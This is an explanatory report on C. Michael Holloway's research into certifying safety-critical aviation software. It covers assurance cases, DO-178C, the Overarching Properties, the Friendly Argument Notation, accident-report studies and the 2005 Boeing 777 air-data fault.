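# C. Michael Holloway on assurance cases and certifying novel aviation software

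## Who is C. Michael Holloway, and what problem runs through the work?

C. Michael Holloway is a computer engineer who studies what would justify believing that safety-critical software, especially aircraft software, is safe. He earned a degree in computer science at the University of Virginia in 1983 and joined the formal methods team at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia, in 1992. Formal methods use mathematical logic to specify software and prove that it meets its specification. In *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*, Holloway (2022) gave his post as senior research computer engineer at Langley and recalled that as a teenager he had planned to become a constitutional lawyer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sponsored part of his later work.

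The problem behind nearly all of Holloway's work is that testing cannot settle whether critical software is safe enough. A usual target for the worst failures is a probability of one in a billion per hour of flight. Holloway (1997) pointed out in *Why Engineers Should Consider Formal Methods* that measuring this by testing would mean running the software for more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would need 114 years. Even a billion hours may be too few. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so a program that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37 percent chance of passing a billion-hour test without a failure. A regulator who approves such software therefore relies on reasoning about how people specified, built and checked it, and much of that reasoning usually goes unstated.

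### Assurance cases

An assurance case is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required quality. When that quality is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, distinguish the parts of such an argument. A simple hypothetical program that lights a low-fuel warning in the cockpit is enough to illustrate them. The program reads a single number between 0 and 255 from a sensor and keeps no memory of earlier readings.

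| Part | What it is | In the fuel-warning case |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The statement that the argument has to establish | The warning software is acceptably safe. |
| Premises | Statements in support of the conclusion | The warning lights at every reading below the limit. It stays dark at every other reading. |
| Evidence | Known facts that need no further argument | The record of a test that ran the program on all 256 readings. |
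| Warrant | The reason why the premises are enough | The hazard analysis lists two hazards, a missing warning and a false one, and the premises rule out both. |
| Assumption | A statement that the case needs but does not argue for | The hazard analysis found every credible hazard. |

The software can be dangerous even if every premise in the table is true. For example, a frozen sensor might keep sending its last good reading while the tank empties, and nobody listed that hazard. Writing down the assumption that every hazard was listed lets a reviewer challenge it, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

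A reviewer might also doubt the evidence, asking whether a test used the same type of processor as the aircraft and the same version of the program. Answers to such questions make up a confidence argument, a separate argument that the main argument's evidence can be trusted. Holloway and Graydon credit researchers at the universities of Virginia and York with proposing this separation in 2011. They present assurance cases as a way to document what engineers already do.

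### DO-178C and the people who approve software

Most makers of airborne software follow a guidance document called DO-178C. It guides the production of software that performs its intended function, with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy the airworthiness rules. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes it, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same content as ED-12C. The series began in 1982, with a revision in 1985 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in December 1992. A joint committee worked on the present version from March 2005 to November 2011, and regulators recognized it in 2013. The committee was told to stay compatible with DO-178B wherever it could. As Holloway and Graydon note, the result was an update, so the core of the guidance dates from 1992. The larger additions went into separate documents on software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming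 and formal methods.

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its misbehavior could have on the aircraft. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the severity falls through levels B, C and D to level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. Each level except E has a set of objectives, such as that the software's requirements comply with those of the wider system, and level A's set is the most rigorous. The activities DO-178C describes for meeting the objectives are suggestions, and a maker may plan others if the certification authority agrees.

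That authority is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Neither certifies software separately; they approve it as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. DO-178C is a means of compliance, a method that regulators accept for showing that a product meets the rules. It contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives makes software safe enough. Holloway and Graydon later tried to fill this gap, which also helped motivate a proposed alternative, the Overarching Properties.

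### The argument for formal methods

In the 1990s Holloway's answer to the limits of testing was proof. Many researchers thought the case for formal methods already won, yet far more practicing engineers rejected them than took them up. Holloway suspected that the fault might lie in the advocates' argument, and took apart a version of it that he and his Langley colleagues had been using themselves. Without its rhetoric it runs like this:

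1. Software is discontinuous. A small change in an input can send the program down a different path, so engineers cannot interpolate between tested inputs as they can with most physical systems.
2. Software is also complex, and complexity breeds design flaws. Since software does not wear out, design flaws are the only way in which it can go wrong.
3. Engineers can handle design flaws in three ways: by testing, by design diversity (separate teams write separate versions, and a voting mechanism masks the errors of any one of them) or by avoiding faults from the start.
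4. Testing would take too long. Diversity helps only if the versions fail independently, and experiments rejected that assumption at the 99 percent confidence level.
5. That leaves fault avoidance. Formal methods are its most rigorous form, and the greater the rigor, the more promising the method. Software engineers should therefore use appropriate formal methods.

Holloway accepted that software has design flaws, that somebody must handle them in critical systems, and that fault avoidance has to be part of the handling. He thought the attack on testing and diversity was unnecessary, because even their strongest supporters want fault avoidance too. He also thought it was likely to lose readers who disagreed with it. The main failure was in the last step, where the argument asserts without support that more rigor is worthwhile, which is what an engineer who doubts formal methods doubts. Holloway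 called this begging the question. That may be slightly too strong, because a general claim about rigor differs from a particular claim about formal methods.

His replacement argument has five propositions. Software engineers strive to be true engineers, and true engineers use appropriate mathematics, so software engineers should use appropriate mathematics. Formal methods are the mathematics of software, so software engineers should use appropriate formal methods.

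The argument is tidy, but its certainty depends on Holloway counting the fourth proposition as true by definition. If formal methods include all the mathematics of software, then the statistics of test results also qualify, and the conclusion no longer favors proof over testing. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) defines formal methods more narrowly, as explicit mathematical models and sound logical reasoning about critical properties. Under that definition the fourth proposition needs evidence, and Holloway gives none. The word "appropriate" also leaves open the engineer's question of which method to use on which part of which system, and at what cost. Holloway did stress the word, and he conceded that many tools of the day "more closely resemble the Wright Flyer than the 777". His argument seems to support "consider", the verb in the paper's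 title, better than "use", the verb in its conclusion.

A year earlier, Holloway and his Langley colleague Ricky Butler had written about cost and tools in "Impediments to Industrial Use of Formal Methods" (1996). They blamed the limited industrial use on inadequate tools, too few good examples and poor transfer from research to industry, and they asked for empirical data. Their article was part of a magazine roundtable in which Dill and Rushby (1996), in "Acceptance of Formal Methods", called the effect of formal methods on mainstream software design disappointing.

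Later surveys support much of this diagnosis. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people at nine organizations, including Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The top barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment, meaning contracts, schedules and staff changes. Gleirscher and Marmsoler collected 216 responses from practitioners and researchers, and found that people in industry intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past but thought them hard to use. Scalability, skills and education were among the main obstacles. Education is more prominent in these answers than in the 1996 list. Both surveys record opinions, so neither can show how many failures formal methods prevent. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite a 2015 review by Graydon that still found little evidence that formal methods make safety arguments more effective. Hall,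 in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, judged from industrial projects that the benefits can be considerable but that adoption does not guarantee them.

By 2026 AI systems can write long proofs that a computer checks step by step, which weakens the old objection that proof takes too much skilled labor. But the specification still has to be right. A checked proof establishes only that a program satisfies the requirements somebody wrote down, so it won't reveal that one is missing.

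### Human error in accident reports

People tend to discover missing requirements through accidents, and from about 2004 Holloway studied accident reports with Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow. They wanted to test the common beliefs that most accidents get blamed on human error and that investigators stop looking once they find a person to blame.

Holloway and Johnson's larger study, *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, covered all 114 full reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted between 1996 and 2004. They extracted the passage on probable causes and contributing factors from each report. Each man then separately split the passages into single causes and sorted these into categories such as human error, company, regulation and design. In one highway report, the Board found that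 a bus driver had fallen asleep, that a second driver had done nothing to stop him, that the bus company and its holding company had supervised their drivers poorly, and that the passengers had no restraints. One analyst counted two human errors, two company causes and one design cause.

Later they merged the categories into individuals, organizations, equipment and other. They put maintenance errors under individuals, even though some probably belonged under organizations, to avoid being accused of inflating the organizational share. The table gives Holloway's counts. Johnson's overall totals are within a point or two of these, but some of his columns for single modes of transport do not add up to 100 percent (his aviation shares total 108 percent).

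| Mode | Reports | Causes due to individuals | Causes due to organizations | Reports citing individuals but no organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42% | 44% | 9 |
| Rail | 28 | 30% | 48% | 5 |
| Highway | 21 | 36% | 42% | 0 |
| Marine | 16 | 24% | 54% | 2 |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9% | 71% | 0 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14% | 67% | 0 |
| All | 114 | 31% | 50% | 16 |

Holloway and Johnson concluded that the criticism of the NTSB is false because the Board consistently looks into organizational factors and cites them more often than simple human error. The 114 reports taken together support this conclusion. Only 16 of them, or 15 by Johnson's count, named an individual's failure without also naming an organization's. The evidence is weaker for aviation, which supplied nine of those reports. More aviation reports cited individuals (70 percent) than organizations (63 percent).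 The sample also leaves out the Board's shorter accident briefs, where a thin investigation would be more likely. The share of causes depends on how the analyst splits a sentence; for example, the bus company and its holding company counted twice for what was arguably one failure.

Johnson and Holloway's Canadian results look different. For *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, they read 27 aviation reports that Canada's Transportation Safety Board published between 1996 and 2002. The board lists causes and contributing factors together, so each analyst had to separate them. Human error made up 56 percent of the primary causes for one analyst and 75 percent for the other. Much of this disagreement came from how each distinguished causes from factors. When causes and factors are counted together, human error makes up 44 percent of one analyst's total and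 45 percent of the other's. They found no trend away from blaming operators over the period.

Company management and regulation together make up only 18 and 24 percent of those totals, yet the introduction to the later NTSB paper describes the Canadian work as having found organizational and other systemic factors cited more often than simple human error. The Canadian counts support that description only if "systemic" includes nearly everything except an operator's mistake. The safer conclusion applies only to the NTSB, whose major investigations generally looked beyond the person nearest to the accident.

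### A masked fault on a Boeing 777

From this reading, Holloway drew the broader lesson that accidents almost always come from somebody's wrong estimate of how likely something was, a remark the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll quotes in *Murphy Was an Optimist*. A flight out of Perth on 1 August 2005 fits that description well.

A Boeing 777-200 bound for Malaysia was climbing on autopilot when the crew saw a low-airspeed advisory. Their displays then showed the aircraft close to a stall and its maximum speed at the same time. The aircraft pitched up, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The autothrottle added thrust in response to the false low speed, and the captain tried to disconnect it but couldn't because a separate arming switch was still on. The crew regained control and returned to Perth.

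In *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, Johnson and Holloway traced the event through the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report. The false data came from the air data inertial reference unit, a computer that takes readings from six accelerometers and passes them to the flight controls and the autopilot. Its designers had built in spare parts so that an airline could postpone repairing a broken component and keep flying. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed and began giving high readings. The software ignored it, as intended, and logged a maintenance message that pilots could not see. Nobody had to replace the unit, and the manufacturer's guidance treated replacement at that stage as an economic decision for the airline, not a safety matter.

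The software also had an error that kept it from checking its record of the failure when the unit restarted, which happened every time the aircraft's electrical system was shut down. Other functions hid this error in early versions, until a change meant to make workshop repairs easier exposed it. Four years after the first failure, accelerometer 6 also failed, and the software went back to using accelerometer 5's readings.

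The same design left the pilots with little help. Other aircraft types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 had no equivalent because its redundant system was supposed to switch to good sensors before bad data could reach the crew. The handbook did contain a table for unreliable airspeed, but the warning that would have directed the pilots to it never appeared. Two other safeguards worked. The flight computer compared the unit's output with that of a secondary unit, and a function that selects middle values reduced the effect of the false readings. Analysts had considered that function unnecessary during development.

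The software complied with DO-178B. Its testers had worked from the original specification, which did not cover this sequence of a failure, a restart and a second failure. A mathematical proof would have caught the error only if somebody had written down that a failed accelerometer must stay excluded after a restart. Johnson and Holloway suggested that the sequence might have seemed too improbable to test in detail, but they labeled this an assumption because investigators rarely see the commercially sensitive design records that would confirm it. They wanted requirements for fault-tolerant software to cover several components failing together, and they wanted software engineers to read accident reports. They also noted that when software is certified by the process that produced it, a failure in one product casts suspicion on every other product of that process. The manufacturer corrected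 the error and then reviewed how its software handled a wide range of other multiple failures.

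## What does DO-178C leave unsaid, and what do the Overarching Properties ask instead?

The software that failed on the Boeing 777 had complied with DO-178B, so compliance had not been enough to make it safe. In his 2012 paper *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway called its successor, DO-178C, "mostly rationale-free" and began to reconstruct the missing argument that compliance makes software safe enough. He completed it with Patrick Graydon, a colleague at Langley. The FAA sponsored the project, which became known as Explicate '78, and the complete assurance case came out in January 2018.

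### Explicate '78

Holloway and Graydon followed three rules to avoid writing the argument they would have liked to find. They used the standard's own words wherever they could. They speculated as little as possible, so they did not supply a reason where neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of supporting information offered one. They also completed the reconstruction before evaluating it. The MITRE Corporation had earlier turned DO-178B into an assurance case chapter by chapter, with the top-level conclusion that developers had taken the document's considerations into account. The top-level conclusion of Holloway and Graydon's assurance case is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

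DO-178C mixes objectives about the product with objectives about the process that makes it. Holloway and Graydon found that the two separate fairly cleanly. Product objectives went into the main argument and process objectives into the confidence argument. At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the main argument has two premises:

- The high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, are a satisfactory refinement of the requirements for the wider system.
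- The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

The confidence argument covers planning, checks on the verification results, control over versions and changes, quality assurance, and dealings with the certification authority.

DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements, which apply from Level C upward, fit the division badly. Low-level requirements are detailed enough to write code from. Holloway and Graydon first put these objectives in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed with the move. Everything that Level A adds to Level B also concerns confidence. On this reading, the extra work at Level A gives people better grounds for believing that a program is correct, but doesn't require it to be correct in any stricter sense than at Level B.

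### The missing warrants

The fuel-warning program from the previous section shows where the reasoning is incomplete. Suppose the aircraft has to warn its crew when 30 minutes of fuel remain, and engineers turn this into a high-level software requirement to light the lamp whenever the sensor reads below 40. At Level D, three premises support the conclusion that this is a satisfactory refinement: the high-level requirement complies with the system requirement, it is accurate and consistent, and engineers can trace it back to the system requirement.

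DO-178C does not define "accurate" for a requirement, so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that an agreed definition exists elsewhere. They also found no explanation of why the three premises are enough. Because they had a rule against speculation, they could only write a trivial warrant, which states that showing the three premises is sufficient for Level D.

Level C adds the premises that the requirements are verifiable, that they follow the developer's written standards, and that the algorithms are accurate. Level B adds compatibility with the computer that will run the software, and requires independence in several of the checks. Lower stakes might well justify less work at Level D, which would explain its shorter list but not why unverifiable requirements are acceptable there.

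The rules on test coverage have the same gap. Coverage analysis measures how much of the code the tests exercise. The table uses the example of a lamp that should light if the fuel is low and the engine is running. For each level, it gives the coverage rule, the fewest tests that satisfy it for this lamp, and the reason Holloway found in the supporting information. Level D has no coverage rule.

| Level | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests | Reason offered |
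|---|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement | 1 | "Deemed satisfactory" |
| B | Every decision, with each possible outcome | 2 | Considered sufficient for the more serious hazard |
| A | Every condition, shown to change the decision by itself | 3 | A compromise between full exploration of the logic and what was practical |

The compromise at Level A came from experience on three aircraft programs, which had borrowed the method from hardware logic testing. For ten conditions joined by "and", the Level A rule requires 11 tests, whereas trying every combination requires 1,024. But the reasons in the table don't include an estimate of how many more errors 11 tests would catch than two tests would.

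### What the argument depends on

Holloway and Graydon found that the reconstruction relies heavily on work outside DO-178C. Its main argument bases a conclusion about safety on premises about correctness alone. That inference holds only if a separate safety process has already put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements. The same process assigns the software level, and assigning it wrongly can lead to too little checking. If the requirements omit a hazard, a manufacturer can follow DO-178C faithfully and still produce software that correctly implements the incomplete requirements. The 777's testers were in a similar position because they worked from an incomplete specification.

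DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities its documents should have, but no objective requires anyone to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

Holloway and Graydon doubted that anyone could recover the missing warrants. Members of the DO-178C committee had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed far less about why, and even less about which levels each objective should apply to. Holloway and Graydon expected that if they guessed at the reasons, every reader would find something to dispute. They also suggested that the lack of stated reasons might explain why applicants report that different assessors demand different things, though the evidence for those differences is anecdotal.

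Holloway and Graydon found the main arguments reasonable in the abstract, but they could not judge the arguments beneath them that way, because those depend on the project. Whether compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough depends on the actual requirements and test records. They saw this as some support for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. For the same reason, Explicate '78 could not settle whether DO-178C is adequate.

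Experience provides only thin evidence that the standard itself makes software safe. In 2012 Holloway called the evidence for DO-178B's success "quite strong", because nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and software-based ground proximity warnings had nearly eliminated one of the most common kinds of crash. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, written after a 2014 workshop on the subject, Graydon and Holloway found this sort of argument unconvincing, since careful developers might produce safe software and also comply with standards without the standards causing the safety. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without the standards. People also don't agree on what it means for a standard to work. It might limit uncertainty about the software, prevent particular mistakes, keep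 out incompetent developers, or give certifiers leverage over a maker. Accidents are too rare for easy statistics, companies guard their defect records, and professional programmers seldom have time to be experimental subjects. The good safety record is evidence for the whole arrangement of experienced teams, regulators and standards, but it can't show how much the standard contributes.

### The three properties

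Explicate '78 ended by observing that an approval method based on arguments looked feasible. The FAA was already pursuing one. In December 2015 it held a workshop where invited specialists from industry and government began looking for a small set of properties sufficient for approving any product on an aircraft. Early drafts of the Explicate '78 case contributed to the first version of that set. Holloway (2019) recalled in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that opinions at the public presentation in Texas in September 2016 ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". A working group settled the present text in April 2019.

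An electric kettle can illustrate the three properties. Its buyers and its maker want it to boil water and to switch off if it runs dry, and the safety rules require the same. The table gives each property in wording close to the working group's own, along with an example of a kettle that fails it.

| Property | What must hold | A kettle that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Measured against the desired behavior, the defined intended behavior is "correct and complete". | The written specification leaves out switching off when dry. |
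| Correctness | Under all "foreseeable operating conditions", the implementation is correct with respect to the defined intended behavior. | The specification includes the cut-off, but limescale on the sensor stops it from working. |
| Innocuity | If the defined intended behavior does not require some part of the implementation, that part has "no unacceptable impact". | The maker reuses a controller with a timer that the kettle doesn't need, and the timer can start the heater while someone is cleaning it. |

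The desired behavior consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from the safety assessment and regulations. The defined intended behavior records these, usually as a set of requirements. The implementation is whatever the applicant wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions, inside and around the product. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. The group avoided words such as "requirements" and "verification" because people tend to ignore a definition of a word they think they already know.

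The Overarching Properties include Innocuity because products contain things that nobody asked for. Makers reuse components that have spare functions, and design decisions create new behavior. DO-178C deals with part of this problem through coverage analysis, which can expose code that no requirement called for.

Intent is the larger change, because it makes the applicant responsible for the quality of the requirements that DO-178C takes as given. It has limits, because the properties assume that stakeholders know enough to express what they need, and the safety assessment remains a separate task. If nobody at the 777's supplier had thought of a failed accelerometer coming back into use after a restart, a complete record of what everyone wanted would still have left it out. Correctness might have helped more. Holloway warned against dismissing internal states as too improbable to count as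 foreseeable, and he and Johnson suspected that this had happened with the 777.

### An oracle named Quinn

Holloway explained the logic with a thought experiment about Quinn, an oracle who is never wrong. If Quinn says an automatic landing system is suitable for an aircraft, a regulator can approve it without knowing who built it or how. Now suppose Quinn refuses to answer that question directly, but will say whether the system possesses Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, and promises that having all three justifies approval. If Quinn says it has all three, the regulator can still approve it with confidence, even without knowing what the three words mean.

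Without Quinn, people have to establish both that the three properties are sufficient for approval and that a particular product has them. Holloway kept these tasks strictly separate.

The working group assumes that the three properties are sufficient but has not shown it. Since 2016 its members have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly. By 2019 nobody had, which Holloway called suggestive. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the definitions rule out most candidates in advance. A flaw that breaks a regulation or contradicts the safety assessment already counts as a failure of one of the properties, and a flaw that no stakeholder could have known about violates the assumption that stakeholders have the necessary knowledge. Holloway argues more convincingly that nobody has shown the current standards to be sufficient in the abstract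 either, and that a good record in practice might be enough for the properties too. The properties do not yet have such a record.

The harder task is showing that a product has the properties. During 2017 and 2018 the working group tried to write fixed criteria for this. Some applied directly to the product and others to the applicant's processes, on the theory that good enough processes would yield products with the properties. The European research project RESSAC tried the properties out in case studies, and the results in the summer of 2018 exposed deficiencies in both kinds of criteria. The group dropped the criteria and chose instead to require an explicit argument for each product. In 2019 it published the properties without a method of evaluation, and Holloway wrote that year that it was too soon to know whether judging arguments would work in practice. Guidance on these arguments,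 known as Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs), followed in January 2022.

### Checklists and arguments

DO-178C fixes the objectives, and an applicant negotiates with the authority over the activities that will meet them. Zamira Daw, an aviation researcher at the University of Stuttgart, and Holloway wrote in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025) that under the Overarching Properties, applicants must also propose the objectives and justify them. They consider checklists efficient when engineers agree on what makes a technology safe, but inadequate until then.

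The properties are meant as an additional route to approval, so companies that prefer DO-178C could keep using it. Holloway suggested that the easiest first attempt would be to offer compliance with an existing guidance document as the process for ensuring that a product has the properties. This may be harder than it sounds, because the applicant would still need to argue that compliance produces Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, and Explicate '78 had found that many of the reasons needed for that argument are missing.

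A common objection is that the properties are too abstract to use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a group with members from Airbus, Thales and Safran, says the properties cannot serve as a complete means of compliance until somebody refines them. Daw and Holloway replied that the properties are deliberately abstract so that the same three can cover technologies that existing standards do not. They listed 14 case studies, including a drone's geofencing system, code generators and neural networks, and concluded that real and realistic projects were using the properties successfully.

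The list shows that engineers can refine the properties into something usable, which Delseny and colleagues said would be necessary. It is weaker evidence of success, because at least half of the cases come from papers that Daw or Holloway co-wrote, one applied the properties to a system that already existed, and Daw and Holloway do not report that a regulator approved any of the 14 products on this basis. In one case, a battery monitor, the engineers could not fully show Intent or Correctness. Daw and Holloway reasonably count that as a useful diagnosis, but it is a different kind of success from an approval.

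### A test on a drone

One of the 14 cases is detailed enough to test the objection. In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher, Holloway and colleagues wrote an argument in 2021 for part of a drone's collision-avoidance system. Daw then worked at Raytheon's research center and Scott Beecher at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The part was an onboard model that estimates how the drone will move. DO-178C suits such a model badly because it calls for detailed low-level requirements and tests of each, but the model's intermediate values don't matter as long as its outputs are accurate and safe. The team therefore proposed using the Overarching Properties for the model and existing standards for everything else.

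For Intent, they needed a record of what the model should do. They used a second, larger model that runs on the ground, which engineers calibrate with data from the real drone. The on-board model has to match its outputs within margins set by the needs of the drone's controls. Further premises cover abnormal inputs, memory and timing. The argument for Correctness mirrors these premises for the finished software. Its part on accuracy goes down to the evidence in four steps:

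1. Identify test cases that cover the whole range of flight conditions.
2. Run them and collect the model's outputs.
3. Find every output that falls outside the margin.
4. Show that none of those outputs makes the drone's control unsafe.

For Innocuity, the team started by assuming that the software had no extra behavior, looked for reasons to doubt this, and turned those reasons into premises. For instance, a simplified physics calculation can become numerically unstable, so the argument has to cover that instability.

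This answers the objection that nobody can connect the properties to a test report. The connection depends on engineering judgments that the properties do not supply, above all that the ground model is accurate enough to stand in for the real drone. Daw and colleagues acknowledged that an evaluator might find this hard to believe and would then have to examine the supporting argument.

Their treatment of known faults is more doubtful. Companies often release software with unresolved problems, such as a response slower than specified, after safety staff have accepted them. The team handled these under Innocuity, as behavior that the requirements do not call for. But software that responds more slowly than its specification allows does not meet that specification, so it fails Correctness as worded. Either the record has to change to permit the slower response, or the property has to allow exceptions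 that its text does not mention.

The study also covered only the writing of such arguments, and no authority judged the result. The team worried that a large number of differently built arguments could overwhelm regulators. They suggested creating a library of approved argument patterns and applying the properties only to parts of a system that existing standards serve poorly. One expert in argumentation and one experienced certification specialist did most of the writing, and the team expected other early users to need a similar pair.

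### Where the FAA stands

The FAA has not adopted the properties as a general means of compliance. In 2021 Daw and colleagues hoped that it "may eventually" issue an advisory circular, the kind of document it uses to recognize DO-178C. A timeline in NASA training slides (2022) showed actual use starting in 2022, with a question mark beside the date. In July 2026 Paul, Prince and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, still described the FAA and NASA as considering the properties as a foundation for approving software that existing standards cannot assure. The FAA sponsored and published their report, with a notice that it is not FAA policy. An applicant may not have to wait for a circular, because the US rule on engine-control software requires an FAA-approved method but does not name one. Daw and colleagues based their hybrid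 proposal on that flexibility.

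## How should a safety argument be written and judged?

An applicant who relies on the Overarching Properties must write an argument, and a regulator must decide whether to believe it. Holloway was working on both problems years before the properties existed.

### Diagrams and text

Engineers commonly draw their assurance cases as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in a 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York, a rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim the argument has to establish. Arrows lead down from it to smaller goals, often through a parallelogram containing the strategy for dividing it. Each branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which contains a reference to the evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. For the fuel-warning program, the top goal would be that the software is acceptably safe, the strategy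 would be to argue over the two hazards, and both branches would end in the test on all 256 readings. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) reuses material from Kelly's thesis, and a third version appeared in 2021.

In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway said he found such diagrams confusing or at least unappealing. He rewrote one GSN diagram in five text forms. The table shows a single claim about the fuel warning in each form.

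| Form | The claim and its evidence |
|---|---|
| Normal prose | We know that the program gives no false warnings because we tested it on all 256 readings. |
| Structured prose | The **claim** is that the program gives no false warnings. The **evidence** is a test on all 256 readings. |
| Outline | Claim 1.2: No false warnings. Evidence 1.2: Test on all 256 readings. |
| Two-column proof | Statement: The program gives no false warnings. Reason: Test on all 256 readings. |
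| Style of the programming language LISP | (claim NoFalseWarning (evidence AllReadingsTest)) |

Holloway had not tested whether people read any of these better than a diagram, and he knew of no experiment that had. He thought a fair one would be very difficult to design. Which format works better probably depends on who is using it and whether they are writing, checking or updating the argument. An experimenter would also have to decide whether it is worse to doubt a good argument or to believe a bad one.

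He still predicted that text would become the main form and diagrams an aid, as in law and philosophy. His only evidence from safety engineering was one prose safety case, the most convincing in an earlier study of his. Its quality may owe more to the people who wrote it than to the format.

### The Friendly Argument Notation

Holloway's own format is the Friendly Argument Notation (FAN), which he first published in 2020. Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, gives the current rules. Here are two linked arguments about the fuel warning:

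```
Believing
    The <warning software> is acceptably safe
is justified by applying
    Elimination of every hazard in the <hazard list>
to these premises
    The warning lights at every reading below the limit   {lights}
    The warning stays dark at every other reading         {dark}
with these bindings
    <warning software>: version 1.0 of the low-fuel program
    <hazard list>: report 12, which lists a missing warning
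                   and a false warning
unless
    The sensor can freeze and keep sending an old reading

Believing
    {lights}
is justified by these premises
    A test ran the <warning software> on every reading below the limit
    The warning lit every time
```

Fixed phrases such as "Believing" and "to these premises" mark the parts of an argument. The text after "is justified by applying" is the warrant, which Holloway calls the reasoning. A binding ties a term to a definition or a real document, so a reviewer knows which version of the software the argument covers. "Unless" introduces a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument. The labels in curly brackets let a premise of one argument serve as the conclusion of the next.

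A writer can replace "justified" with "required" to state that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. That would be wrong in the first argument, because the hazard list may be incomplete.

### Judging an argument step by step

Kimberly Wasson, of the electric-aircraft company Joby Aviation, wrote a guide with Holloway to arguments about the Overarching Properties (OPRAs). Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, recommend a procedure called iTest:

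1. Isolate one argument, meaning a single conclusion with its immediate premises and reasoning.
2. Interrogate it. Is the form proper? Is each premise believable and relevant? Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge? Does the argument give as much confidence as the decision needs?
3. Iterate until every single argument has an assessment.
4. Integrate the results. Every single argument must pass, and every path must end in premises that the audience believes.

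A premise can be believable because everyone, or everyone in the field, accepts it, because another argument or an accepted document supports it, or because all the parties have agreed to assume it. Early in a project, an assessor can also provisionally accept a premise whose support is due later. In the example above, {dark} is such a premise because nobody has yet argued for it. Even so, the assessor should refuse the conclusion until someone deals with the frozen sensor.

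OPRAs need some extra checks. They must use the working group's definitions and refer to documents that the properties require, such as the safety assessment and the record of foreseeable operating conditions. In one exercise, the assessor rejects an argument because it takes its definitions from an old, unpublished presentation. The assessor must also enforce the working group's constraints on how applicants show the properties. For example, applicants must demonstrate Correctness in the real system or in an environment that represents it.

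The guide is least specific about the hardest part of an assessor's decision, which is knowing how much confidence the assurance level calls for. Wasson and Holloway wrote that only case studies would clarify how this requirement works in practice. They drew on intuition and experience for their advice on the constraints. They also thought that beyond tens of linked arguments, or perhaps a few hundred, people lose track and can no longer negotiate over the content.

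### Evidence without argument

In FAN, every premise must be a proposition, which rules out the common shortcut of citing a document as a premise. One of Holloway's exercises concludes that a procedure for disposing of toxic waste is unlikely to harm anyone, and gives as its premises the environmental impact statements, the hazard identification and the hazard analysis. The argument is invalid because these are documents. Naming them doesn't tell the reader what they concluded, and the impact statements may have predicted that the procedure would poison a river.

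Holloway has long warned against treating evidence as a substitute for argument. In 2008 he wrote that evidence is unexplained without an argument, and that an argument is unconvincing without adequate evidence. Wasson and Holloway use the phrase "an uninterrogated graphical checklist" for diagrams that place one conclusion above a long row of premises, often pointing directly to evidence, and give no rationale anywhere.

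The 2023 version of FAN now lets writers leave the reasoning unstated and go directly from the conclusion to the premises, as in the second argument above. This saves effort when the link is obvious. But missing warrants were the main gap that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C, and an assessor who strictly follows the 2022 guide would reject such an argument for leaving out the reasoning.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

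An argument can have all the right parts and still contain bad reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Holloway and three University of Virginia researchers, including Greenwell and Knight, looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases. Two came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. One covered a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary study for Eurocontrol's whole airspace. The third case concerned a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Two of the researchers read each case independently and then agreed on a combined list of the fallacies they found.

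| Safety case | Fallacies marked by reviewer A | By reviewer B | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 2 |

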